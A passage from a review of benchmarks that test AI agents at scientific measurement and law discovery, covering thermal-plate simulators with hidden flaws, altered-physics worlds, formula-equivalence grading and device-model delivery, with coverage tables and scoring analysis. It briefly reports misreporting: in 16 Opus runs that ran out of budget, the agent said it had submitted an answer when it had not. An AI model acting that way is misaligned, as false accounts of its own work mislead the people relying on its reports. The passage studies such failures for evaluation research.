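A chi-squared test at the 1% level would have rejected the fit, along with the planets, in the one failure that Liu and colleagues describe in detail. Stargazer therefore gives strong evidence that residuals within 1.5 times the noise are a poor guide to whether an agent has found the right planets. It gives much less evidence about fits at the noise floor, where the main reasons to distrust the parameters are still mathematical arguments about degeneracy and model discrepancy.

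## Thermal measurements with a flawed simulator

In Stargazer, agents reported planets without saying how sure they were, and the equations they fitted were correct for most of the simulated stars. Laboratories seldom have exactly correct equations. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) gave agents a heat-flow simulator that might lack some of the physics and asked them to estimate each property of a material with a 95% interval.

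When the simulator was missing physics, seven of the nine language models gave intervals that contained the true value only 20% to 62% of the time. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, reached 94% and 99%. The seven models with low coverage mostly based their answers on bad fits, with residuals typically 14 to 30 times the noise. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that agents ignore poor fits than that good fits mislead them.

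### Heating a plate

An agent has to measure the properties of a plate of known thickness and unknown material. A heater warms the front face, and the rear face loses heat to the air. The simulator solves the standard equation for heat flowing in one direction,

$$\rho c\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = k\,\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2},$$

where $T$ is the temperature at depth $x$ and time $t$. The conductivity $k$ describes how easily heat flows through the material, and $\rho c$ is the heat needed to warm a unit volume by one degree. A third parameter, $h$, sets how fast the rear face loses heat for each degree above the air temperature. The agent must report all three.

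The agent starts with the data from one experiment and can design up to four more, choosing the heater's power and timing, the duration, and the positions of the thermometers. A fitting tool returns the best parameter values, the misfit at each thermometer, and error bars calculated as if the simulator were exactly right. The agent must also predict a temperature in an experiment it is not allowed to run, with three times the permitted power and duration.

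The "real" plate is also a simulation, so Weston and colleagues know its true properties exactly. They run it on a grid four times finer in space and time, include extra physics where a task requires it, and add random noise of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 degrees to the thermometer readings.

### The hidden flaws

The simulator can lack four kinds of physics: a conductivity that changes with temperature, a glued joint inside the plate, radiation from the hot front face, and heat escaping through the sides.

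The joint shows how such a gap turns into a wrong answer. Once the temperatures have settled, a heat flow $q$ per unit area through a plate of thickness $L$ produces a temperature difference of $qL/k$ between the faces. A joint with thermal resistance $R$ adds $qR$. The simulator has no joint, so it can reproduce the larger difference only with a lower conductivity $k'$:

$$\frac{L}{k'} = \frac{L}{k} + R.$$

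If the joint has 14% of the plate's resistance, the fitted conductivity is 12% too low, an error the size of one in the paper's examples. The fitted curve looks almost perfect, but the misfit reaches about 25 times the noise and follows a clear pattern.

In other tasks, the simulator's default grid or time step is too coarse, which causes errors that an agent could mistake for missing physics. In some, the physics is right but the first dataset cannot separate the three parameters. Some tasks offer a menu of simulators, which may or may not include a correct one, and some combine a coarse grid with missing physics. In about 30% of the tasks, nothing is wrong. These controls catch agents that distrust every simulator.

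### Scoring an interval

An agent could always be right by reporting that the conductivity lies between a thousandth and a thousand. Weston and colleagues therefore use the interval score, which also charges for width. For a reported interval from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, all as base-10 logarithms,

$$\mathrm{IS} = (u-l) + 40\,(l-y)_+ + 40\,(y-u)_+,$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

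Suppose the true conductivity is 0.70 and an agent reports an interval from 0.80 to 1.75. The interval's width is $\log_{10}(1.75/0.80) = 0.340$, and it misses the true value by $\log_{10}(0.80/0.70) = 0.058$. The score is $0.340 + 40 \times 0.058 = 2.66$. A wide interval from 0.35 to 1.40 contains the true value, so its score is just its width, 0.60. A narrow interval from 0.68 to 0.72 also contains the true value and scores 0.025.

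The factor of 40 makes it best for an agent to report the 95% interval it really believes. Raising the upper end by a small amount $d$ always adds $d$ to the penalty, but removes $40d$ if the true value is higher still. The change is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of this is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 2.5% on each side. The instructions also warned agents that a narrow interval that missed would receive a much larger penalty than a needlessly wide one.

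### Coverage with and without the right physics

Weston and colleagues ran each language model three times on 93 tasks, 38 of which had missing physics and no correct simulator available. The table gives coverage in percent at default settings, counting runs without a submission as misses. The last column covers only the missing-physics tasks and shows the median root-mean-square residual of the fit behind each answer, as a multiple of the noise.

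| | Nothing wrong | Weak data | Coarse solver | Right simulator on menu | Missing physics | Final misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 25.8 |
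| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 83 | 37 | 96 | 39 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96 | 88 | 83 | 97 | 38 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88 | 86 | 37 | 85 | 22 | 30.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 90 | 86 | 77 | 94 | 20 | 21.4 |

When the right physics was available, the current Claude models and Astra almost always gave intervals that contained the true value. Their good results on weak data are partly due to the fitting tool, whose error bars widen automatically when the data barely constrain a parameter. The error bars stay narrow when physics is missing, so the agent has to notice the problem itself.

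Language models give overconfident intervals on other tasks too. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that older language models' 99% intervals for rough numerical estimates contained the answer 65% of the time.

The four current Claude models and Astra also predicted the forbidden measurement within their stated range in every run with missing physics, including the runs in which they got the properties wrong. Weston and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that graded predictions would have passed most of the models. That depends on the grading method, because a model can also succeed by stating a wide enough range.

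There is some evidence that these predictions needed wide ranges or some correction. Before testing any language model, Weston and colleagues ran simple scripts on practice tasks. A script that only fitted the supplied simulator had an interval score of 206 on the forbidden measurement, compared with 6 for a more careful script. Some of those tasks had coarse solvers, so missing physics may not explain the whole difference. Still, extrapolating the fit was clearly a poor way to predict. An interval score for the agents' predictions might have separated good models from bad ones, which a count of hits could not do.

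### The misfit was there to see

Weston and colleagues write that every model's fits "looked excellent". The plotted curves may look excellent, but the last column of the table shows that the fits are poor relative to the noise. A residual 14 to 30 times the noise gives a reduced chi-squared of roughly 200 to 900. The fitting tool reported the misfit to the agents, and another tool tested whether the residuals were random.

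Even the mildest flaws should have been detectable. Weston and colleagues set the severity of missing physics by the misfit it causes, with levels at 2, 5 and 15 times the noise. A misfit of twice the noise raises reduced chi-squared to about $1 + 2^2 = 5$, while chance alone would move it by only about 0.14 with 100 readings. Because severity is set by misfit, the benchmark does not test flaws that don't affect the residuals, such as a machine that loses a tenth of its work at every level of effort.

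In this benchmark, fit was a good guide to which language models to trust. Even Stargazer's lenient limit of 1.5 times the noise would have rejected more than half of the answers from each of the seven failing models, while accepting at least half of Astra's and about half of Fable's.

Goodness of fit was a worse guide to individual answers. A median misfit of 1.4 corresponds to a reduced chi-squared of about 2, which a standard test on 100 readings would firmly reject, yet Astra's intervals were mostly right. When the failing models based an answer on data that the simulator fitted well, their coverage was still only 61%, compared with 41% otherwise. Those runs are the closest the study comes to a good fit with wrong parameters, but there were only 19 of them.

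### Measuring where the simulator is accurate

Astra succeeded without giving wide intervals. On missing-physics tasks, its median error was about 0.2% and its intervals typically extended about 3% either side of the estimate. Opus 5.5 had a median error of 17% on these tasks, and its intervals typically extended 8% either side.

The difference came from the experiments. Astra used all four of its extra experiments, while Opus used about two. In 70% of runs, Astra included one with at most half the initial heater power, compared with 8% for Opus. Astra also ran short experiments, which ended before much heat could escape through the sides. It then based its answer on a single dataset in 96% of runs. Opus more often fitted several datasets together, including ones that the simulator could not reproduce.

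For a glued joint, Astra placed thermometers inside the plate. In one run it found an unusually large temperature drop between a quarter and half of the way through, so it calculated the conductivity from the temperature gradient elsewhere. This method does not require the joint's resistance, because the steady-state gradient in the intact material is $q/k$ with or without a joint.

In one practice task, the plate's conductivity was 0.70 at room temperature and rose as the plate warmed. The simulator assumed a constant conductivity, so each fit returned roughly an average over the temperatures in that experiment. Opus ran two experiments, both with strong heating, and got two different conductivities. It could have extended a straight line through them back to zero temperature rise, which gives 0.71. Instead it reported a compromise of 1.2, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.75, whose score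 of 2.66 was given above. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.72.

Measurement laboratories use the same extrapolation. *A social system for production and utilization of thermophysical quantity data* (Baba and Akoshima, 2014) describes how researchers at Japan's national metrology institute heat a sample with laser pulses of different energies. They plot the apparent diffusivity (conductivity divided by heat capacity) against the temperature rise, and define the material's diffusivity as the value extrapolated to zero rise.

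That practice supports Weston and colleagues' decision to grade agents against the room-temperature conductivity. They acknowledge that an average over the experiment's temperatures would also be defensible, and their printed task instructions don't specify a temperature. An agent might therefore have reported that average correctly and been marked wrong. This ambiguity can't explain most of the failures, though. Opus's coverage was 73% when the conductivity changed with temperature but only 35% when heat escaped through the sides, where the ambiguity doesn't arise.

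Averages can hide weaknesses in the successful models too. Astra's overall coverage of 94% is close to the ideal 95%, but its coverage was 100% for changing conductivity and only 85% for side losses. Its typical interval was more than ten times as wide as its typical error, when about three times would be enough if the errors were normally distributed. So Astra's intervals were too wide in most cases and too narrow in a few. Fable did better on side losses, with 97% coverage.

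### Naming the flaw is not enough

An agent can recognize that a plate contains a joint and still report the conductivity from a simulator that omits the joint. To measure how often agents recognized the flaw, Weston and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and Astra judge each run's written conclusions without being told which model wrote them. A diagnosis counted as correct only if both judges agreed that the conclusions named the hidden effect.

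Fable named the flaw in 89% of runs, Astra in 66%, Opus in 35%, and every other model in 25% or fewer. Opus's intervals contained the truth 77% of the time when it named the flaw and 62% of the time overall, which implies about 54% when it did not name it. Naming the flaw was therefore associated with better answers, though perhaps only because some flaws are easier both to recognize and to correct.

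Astra's coverage was 100% when it named the flaw and still 82% when it didn't. It identified side losses in only one of 33 runs, but short experiments reduced their effect. A grader who rewarded correct explanations would have underrated Astra on these tasks and overrated Opus on others.

The two judges agreed on whether the diagnosis was correct for 98% of conclusions. Both were also among the models being tested, and nobody compared their verdicts with those of human experts. They were, however, much stricter than the keyword search that Weston and colleagues used first, which credited Opus with naming the flaw in 59% of runs.

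### What advice changed

Weston and colleagues next added advice to the instructions for the three Claude 5.5 models. General reminders about good scientific practice helped only Opus, and only slightly. In a second hint, they explained that the tool's error bars assume a correct simulator, and asked the agents to estimate the possible bias and widen their intervals. This hint made no detectable difference to coverage or score.

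Weston and colleagues take this to mean that the agents' problem was not a reluctance to widen their intervals, but the result is also consistent with agents not widening them enough. Wider intervals would have improved the scores. An interval that ends 0.035 short of the truth on the logarithmic scale loses 1.4 points, while extending both ends by that much loses only 0.07. Many of the task statements already included an instruction to allow for an inadequate simulator when setting intervals, so the hint partly repeated it.

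The hint suggested estimating the bias by comparing fits to different parts of the data, but this may not be good enough either. A script that estimated the simulator's error from early and late readings reached only 47% coverage on practice tasks with both a coarse solver and missing physics. If a flaw biases every fit in the same direction, the fits can agree and all be wrong.

The third hint described Astra's strategy, which was to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, such as weaker heating or shorter times, check that the simulator fits the data from those conditions to within the noise, and use only those data. The agents followed this strategy, and the interval score improved by a factor of 2.5 for Opus, 1.6 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Haiku. Coverage rose by only 4, 0 and 7 percentage points respectively, because the intervals shrank along with the errors.

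Weston and colleagues had written this hint after looking at Astra's runs on the same tasks, so they preregistered a repeat on newly generated tasks. The score improved by factors of 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7, again with almost no change in coverage.

The hint raised Opus's coverage from 73% to 98% when conductivity changed with temperature, but it barely helped with joints or side losses. This is largely because the bias from a changing conductivity shrinks as the temperature rise shrinks. The effects of a joint or of side losses, however, are proportional to the temperature rise, so halving the heater's power halves every temperature rise in the plate, including the part that the simulator cannot reproduce, and the fitted conductivity stays just as wrong.

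Gentle heating is risky, however, because it makes the misfit smaller relative to the noise. If a joint causes a misfit of ten times the noise, cutting the power to a tenth reduces the misfit to the level of the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. An agent that then checked the fit, as the hint recommends, could conclude that the simulator was accurate under those conditions.

Radiation is an intermediate case. A black surface at absolute temperature $T$, in surroundings at $T_0$, loses heat at a rate per unit area of

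$$\sigma_B\,(T^4 - T_0^4) \approx 4\sigma_B T_0^3\,(T - T_0)$$

for small temperature rises, where $\sigma_B$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Near room temperature this is about 6 watts per square metre for each degree, comparable with the cooling effect of still air. Gentle heating removes the part of the loss that grows faster than the temperature rise, but not the proportional part. For that the experiment also has to be short, and the Claude 5.5 models mostly heated gently without shortening the experiment. Opus's typical error with radiation fell from about 11% to 4%, but its intervals narrowed even more, and its coverage went from 70% to 63%.

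### What longer reasoning changed

Letting the Claude 5.5 models reason for longer helped far more than advice did. The table shows results on the missing-physics tasks. "Gentle heating" means the agent ran at least one experiment at no more than half the initial power. "Tokens" is the median number of output tokens per run.

| | Coverage (%) | Named the flaw (%) | Gentle heating (%) | Final misfit | Output tokens |
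|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, default | 62 | 35 | 8 | 21.2 | 3,500 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 76 | 65 | 21 | 7.9 | 5,100 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 97 | 92 | 32 | 3.2 | 47,200 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 93 | 93 | 18 | 5.1 | 75,700 |
| Fable 5.2, low | 80 | 45 | 47 | 10.6 | 2,800 |
| Fable 5.2, medium | 85 | 61 | 53 | 5.5 | 4,100 |
| Fable 5.2, default | 99 | 89 | 50 | 1.5 | 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94 | 66 | 70 | 1.4 | 3,300 |
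| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 100 | 71 | 71 | 1.5 | 19,200 |

In a comparison that Weston and colleagues had preregistered, Opus's interval score was 23 times better at the maximum setting than at its default. Its score at the maximum setting was statistically indistinguishable from Astra's default score. Sonnet and Haiku also improved greatly, reaching coverage of 89% and 90%.

Unlike Astra, Opus seldom heated gently, even at its maximum setting. Instead it chose the most trustworthy of its datasets and reported an uncertainty that allowed for the simulator's error. Its final fits still missed the data by about five times the noise, so a strict residual test would have rejected most of these reports even though their intervals were usually right. The test would have correctly detected the simulator's error, but Opus had already accounted for it.

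Opus's coverage is slightly lower at the maximum setting than at extra high because some runs used up their text budget. Of 198 runs at the maximum setting across the wider set of tasks, 33 ended without an answer, and in 16 of those the agent said it had submitted one. With twice the budget, 22 of the 33 submitted an answer, and coverage on the missing-physics tasks rose to 99%.

More reasoning was not enough for every model. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus at maximum, and reached 38%. Higher settings did not detectably improve the scores of Sonnet 4.5, Gemma or Muse, though Sonnet 4.5 and Muse wrote only slightly more at those settings. Length also does not explain all of the difference between Fable and Opus, because Fable at its low setting wrote less than Opus at its default and still had better coverage.

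### Other flaws and human experts

All these results come from one kind of experiment. Weston and colleagues chose well-known pitfalls of thermal measurement as the flaws, so the agents' training data probably covered them. An agent can also usually find conditions that reduce the effect of these flaws, or thermometer positions that avoid it. But Astra's strategy might fail on O'Hagan's object that heats and cools, because no range of measurements he tried suited both parameters.

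Nobody has given the same tasks to people, so we don't know how well a human expert would do. Published measurements suggest that 95% coverage is hard to reach. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. In studies where laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer, 35% of pairs differed by more than twice their combined standard uncertainty. If the errors were normally distributed and the stated uncertainties were correct, only 4.6% would. For comparisons of measurement standards between national laboratories, the figure was 23%. Bailey counted disagreements between laboratories, not intervals that missed a known true value, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the agents' coverage.

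Thermal measurements have produced such disagreements too. In *International comparison on thermal-diffusivity measurements for iron and isotropic graphite* (Akoshima, Hay and colleagues, 2013), four national institutes measured matching samples and extrapolated to zero temperature rise. Most of the results agreed, but some were far from the reference value. Baba and Akoshima report that one institute's data deviated systematically because its detector responded too slowly. Extrapolation would not remove that error, because the detector is just as slow when the pulse is weak. The thermometers in Weston and colleagues' simulated plates have random noise but no faults of this kind, so Astra's typical error of 0.2% may not carry over to a real laboratory.

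## Discovering laws in simulated worlds

In the thermal tasks, some agents predicted a forbidden measurement within their stated range but got the material's properties wrong. Those agents started with an equation, but sometimes an agent has to find the equation too. An obvious test of the equation it proposes is how well it predicts held-out data. A wrong equation, like wrong parameters, can pass this test if its predictions are close enough to those of the right one. In a simulated world, the evaluator knows the true law and can check for this.

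### Worlds with altered physics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 worlds where particles move in a plane under unusual forces. In one world, the force periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The agent is told only that the physics may differ from ours. It chooses where and how fast to release test particles and when to measure them, then receives their positions with 5% noise.

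After at most 16 rounds of experiments, the agent submits an explanation in words and a Python function that calculates how particles move. The function can have up to five adjustable parameters, which the evaluation software refits to some of the agent's data. The prediction error is the mean squared distance between predicted and true positions for particles the agent never saw, divided by the variance of their paths. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against a rubric that experts wrote for that world. A run passes if the prediction error is below 0.1 and the explanation score is at least 0.9.

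Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven language models, all from May 2026 or earlier, five times in each world. The table gives results for six of them.

| | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error | Runs passed (%) | Worlds passed in five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
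| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |

The two models with the most accurate predictions also had the highest explanation scores. GPT-5.5's typical error was a fifth of Opus's, but its explanation score was 0.02 lower, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of 0.03 on each score. Wiemann and colleagues nevertheless cite this result as evidence that better prediction does not always mean better understanding.

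The pass counts are better evidence. About 24 of GPT-5.5's 110 runs passed on both scores. In the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues made public, GPT-5.5 met the error limit in 35 of 55 runs. If the limit was the same in both analyses, at least 11 of those 35 runs must have failed on explanation. Opus met the error limit less often in those worlds, in 25 of 55 runs, but passed on both scores more often overall, in about 29 of 110.

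GPT-5.5's error kept falling as it got more rounds of experiments, but its explanations did not improve noticeably after four rounds. Opus improved on both scores up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then refine its parameters.

### A low score for a law that was probably right

A low explanation score does not always mean the agent's law was wrong. In the "fractional" world, an agent running Qwen3.5 proposed an attractive force that falls with the square of the distance. Its predictions were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.0005, but its explanation scored only 0.5. The judge wrote that the agent had missed the world's distinguishing feature, a fractional Laplacian, which generalizes the operator that relates a source to its field in ordinary gravity.

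In a plane, the operator $(-\nabla^2)^\alpha$ gives a point source a force proportional to

$$r^{2\alpha-3}.$$

Ordinary two-dimensional gravity has $\alpha = 1$ and a force of $1/r$. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the force is exactly inverse-square, and its strength is $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$. The agent had estimated 0.16, and the refit gave 0.17. Wiemann and colleagues don't state $\alpha$ in their description of this world, but elsewhere they give the correct strength of its force as $1/(2\pi)$. The agent therefore probably had the right force law and lost half the marks for not naming the operator behind it. The judge also described the inverse-square force as typical of the ordinary Laplacian in two dimensions, but that force is $1/r$.

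GPT-5.5 had at least 11 accurate runs with low explanation scores, and some of them may be cases like this. Wiemann and colleagues do not compare the judge's scores with those of human physicists. They acknowledge that the judge, a Claude model, might favour other Claude models, but note that it scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher when agents had only two, four or eight rounds. This is weak evidence against bias, because a judge that slightly favoured Claude could still score a much better GPT-5.5 explanation higher.

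Neither score tests parameter recovery closely. In a world where the force fades beyond a "screening length" of 2, the rubric allows full marks for any estimate from about 1 to 4. In the ordinary gravity world, an Opus run submitted the correct law with the correct strength, 0.159. The refit then raised the strength to 0.191, 20% too high, because this reduced the fitting error by 7%. The submission still passed on both scores.

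### When two formulas count as the same law

Another approach is to grade the formula itself. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) has 324 tasks based on altered laws from 12 areas of physics. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The agent runs experiments and submits a formula, which gets a "symbolic accuracy" of 1 if it is mathematically equivalent to the altered law and 0 otherwise.

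Equivalent formulas can look quite different. Malus's law, one of the originals, gives the intensity of polarized light after a filter at angle $\theta$:

$$I_0\cos^2\theta = \tfrac12 I_0\,(1+\cos 2\theta).$$

The two sides agree at every angle, but comparing them symbol by symbol would mark one of them wrong. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a language model to judge equivalence, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. Later papers have kept this approach with other judges. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 4 Argon.

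The judge ignores the values of physical constants, so it accepts a formula with the right form even if its gravitational constant is ten times too large and it predicts badly. It does check exponents, and it rejects a law with an exponent of 1.52 instead of 1.5. That law can still predict very well, since the error changes the ratio of the forces at two distances by only 1.4% when one distance is double the other. Symbolic accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a formula predicts.

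Zheng and colleagues measure prediction separately, with

$$\mathrm{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\ln(\hat y_i+1)-\ln(y_i+1)\right]^2}.$$

As the noise added to the experiments increased, GPT-5-mini's symbolic accuracy fell steadily, while this prediction error stayed fairly stable. The agent evidently kept finding formulas that predicted about as well but had the wrong form.

However, the prediction score may penalize errors too little. Adding 1 inside the logarithm makes the score insensitive to relative errors in small outputs. If the true value is 0.001 and the formula gives 0.002, the contribution is only about 0.001, even though the error is 100%. The official software also discards outliers, which may be the points where a wrong formula fails.

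Zheng and colleagues also found that being able to run code made some agents worse at finding the law. Gemini 2.5 Flash's symbolic accuracy, for example, fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. They think the stronger models used code to refine a formula that was already good enough instead of looking for a different one. Their evidence for this is suggestive but indirect, and includes a count of words such as "alternatively" and "verify" in the model's reasoning.

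An agent can score highly for finding true laws and still make false claims. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British research funding agency, gave an agent up to 24 hours in each of five simulated worlds with about five hidden rules each. Language models counted how many of the rules each submitted theory contained, and humans checked many of the results. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world but no more than three in the ecology, genetics and physics worlds. Rowstron and Chadha note that a theory with three true rules and two invented ones can score the same as one with only the three true rules. They also report each model's best of three runs, but in real research nobody could use the answers to pick the best run.

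### Predictions and scientific validity on real data

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested whether formulas that better predict unseen data are also more scientifically valid. They gave agents 118 problems from published research and scored each proposed formula on data the agent had not seen, which in some tasks came from different materials or conditions. They also scored scientific validity, using rubrics based on the source papers. In one nuclear-physics task, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

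When the formulas from every pair of language models were compared on each problem, the formula that predicted better was also the more valid one in only 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Pairs with equal validity counted as half an agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50%. If half the pairs were ties, for example, the rate among the others would be about 57%. Agreement rose to 66.4% when the predictive scores were far apart. The judging is more trustworthy than in *DiscoverPhysics*, because the judge agreed with a panel of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

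In a second test, agents experimented on a simulator that followed an altered version of a published law. Models with better average predictions on the real data also recovered more of the altered laws, with a correlation of 0.83. But for GPT-6, the correlation across individual problems was 0.06, so how well it predicted the real data on a problem was almost no guide to whether it would find the hidden law in the simulated version. The two tests use different formulas and data, so comparing them does not show how often an accurate formula has the wrong structure. The results do suggest that a model's average predictive score is a poor reason to trust a particular law it proposes.

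### A correct result with a false explanation

In *Position* (Eulig, 2026), agents worked with a simulated light detector buried in ice and had to find out whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon, a heavier relative of the electron, travels in a straight line and sends some light directly to the detector, so its photons start arriving in a short burst. An electron creates a shower of particles, which spreads the light over about 10 nanoseconds. A good way to tell them apart is by the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one. In the relevant runs, this share averaged 37% for muons and 17% for electrons when the particle passed 10 metres from the detector.

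Five runs with Claude Opus 4.6 received no hint of what to measure. In three of them, the agent measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's total time span. At 10 metres, this share separated electrons from muons well, averaging 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents attributed the difference to a sharper early burst from the compact electron shower, but the opposite is true.

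The real reason was the number of photons. Electron events had a median of 114 photons and muon events only 14, so an electron event was more likely to include a very late photon. That photon lengthened the time span, so more of the other photons fell within its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons, both averages were 51%. Testing the method on new events at 10 metres would have confirmed that it worked without revealing that the explanation was false.

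Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and found it in 4 of 20 runs with Opus and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference abstract of *Position* reports 4 of the 8 Gemini runs, but the full paper treats one of these as an ordinary failure because the claimed separation at 10 metres was close to chance. Eulig classified all the runs alone, and the sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

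In the fourth Opus case, the instructions falsely claimed that electrons have the larger early share. The agent checked this against its data and rejected it. It then recommended using the spread of arrival times instead, saying that the muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, hardly more than the 6.5 for electrons. An agent may therefore catch a mistake in its instructions and still miss a similar one of its own.

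### Testing where rival laws disagree

Suppose law A is true, law B is its rival, and both have fixed parameters. On new measurements with uncertainties $\sigma_i$, B's chi-squared will exceed A's by an average of

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\frac{\hat y_i^{A}-\hat y_i^{B}}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Held-out data can therefore distinguish the laws only if their predictions differ by enough, relative to the noise.

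The world whose force alternates as $\cos(\pi t/2)$ shows how much the choice of conditions can matter. Wiemann and colleagues describe two Opus runs that differed only in their random seed. In one, the agent measured particles over long periods and discovered the oscillation. In the other, it measured only short periods, saw no change in the force, and submitted a constant force.

Consider a particle that starts at rest with acceleration $a$ and moves too little for its distance from the source to matter. After time $t$, the constant force has moved it by $\tfrac12 at^2$ and the alternating force by

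$$\frac{4a}{\pi^2}\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi t}{2}\right).$$

At $t = 0.5$, the two displacements are $0.125a$ and $0.119a$. At $t = 4$, they are $8a$ and zero. The difference is about 1,300 times larger at $t = 4$, so with equal noise, one measurement then distinguishes the two as well as about 1.6 million measurements at $t = 0.5$.

Distance can matter just as much. In the world with a screening length of 2, the true force is proportional to $K_1(r/2)$, a function that falls off exponentially at large distances. An agent running DeepSeek-R1 submitted a force of $r^{-1.5}$. If the two forces match at a distance of 1, they differ by at most about 5% up to a distance of 2, but at a distance of 10 the agent's force is 13 times too strong.

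The same principle applies to other wrong laws that agents submitted in these worlds.

| True physics | What an agent proposed | Where the difference is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten invisible sources | Stronger visible sources | Close to an invisible source |
| Three kinds of source, one repulsive | Sources that are all alike | Close to a single source |
| A force that follows different power laws at short and long range | One power law | Outside the range where that law fits |

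Every run by Opus and GPT-5.5 failed on prediction in the worlds with invisible sources and with three kinds of source, so the held-out particles did reveal the missing physics. The agents sometimes had evidence of it themselves. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration several times larger than the visible particles could explain, but attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

Extreme conditions can also make a correct law fail. In a world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the right force but failed because one held-out particle was heading straight for the source. The calculated force becomes enormous near the source, and the prediction error came from how the programs handled this numerically, not from the physics. One submission set no limit on the force, so its simulation threw the particle far out of the system.

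Even when nobody knows the true law, an evaluator can test an explanation under conditions where it could prove wrong. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), for example, grades forecasts of the results of interventions that the agent has not tried. Eulig proposes a similar check for explanations, in which a reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict which particle will have the larger value at a distance the agent did not use to support its claim, then runs the simulation at that distance.

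The check flagged four of the seven false explanations. The other three came from the runs that used the first part of each event's time span, where the agents had mostly admitted that the method weakened with distance. Catching these three required recomputing the result with a measure already known to be sound, which may not exist in new research. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven does not show how often the checks would catch false explanations in other runs. A false explanation may also pass because it happens to predict correctly at the chosen distance.

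An explanation can fail the check and still be right, because each simulation had only 50 events. In one flagged explanation, the agent predicted that arrival times would spread more for muons than for electrons at every distance, but its own run at 25 metres gave a spread of 8.0 nanoseconds for muons and 8.9 for electrons. Combining many runs gave the predicted order, though 5 of 26 single runs at that distance reversed it. Before rejecting an explanation on this basis, a reviewer should run enough events to rule out a chance reversal.

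## Device models accepted on their behaviour

Engineering companies often buy computer models of motors, valves and other devices from outside suppliers. The supplier receives a description of the device and some measurements, and the client accepts the model if it reproduces the measurements closely enough. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents the supplier's job and examined what a client learns when a model passes.

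One agent delivered a model of an electric drive that fits every measurement but puts out almost twice as much energy as it takes in. No other model had this fault. Of the 80 models of simulated devices that passed the main tests, 74 also had the right parameters. Most failures were poor fits that agents delivered anyway.

### Five devices and five tests

Four of the devices were simulations with random noise added: a weight on a spring, a sled on a spring, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a drive train in which a battery-powered motor turns a braked shaft through a gear. The fifth was a real switching magnet, whose coil pulls a metal plate shut. The descriptions of the simulated devices left something for the agent to discover. The sled's description, for example, did not mention friction.

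The agents wrote their models in Modelica, a language for connecting ready-made components such as resistors, springs and gears. They had to model the physics with components from its standard library, so that an engineer could later replace a part or change its value. For the simulated devices, the instructions gave the noise level but not how close the fit had to be.

Sixteen language models took part, with at least three runs on each device they attempted. Seven of them never produced a good fit and dropped out early. The other nine made 138 runs on the simulated devices. Frochte and Schmidt graded the delivered files in separate layers:

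| Layer | What a model must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Conformance | Compile, and use only permitted library components for the physics |
| Parameters | Have fitted values close to the true ones, usually within 1% to 5% |
| Behaviour | Keep every RMS residual within $\sqrt2$ times the noise |
| Physical invariant | Have equal electrical and mechanical power at the motor, to within 1% |
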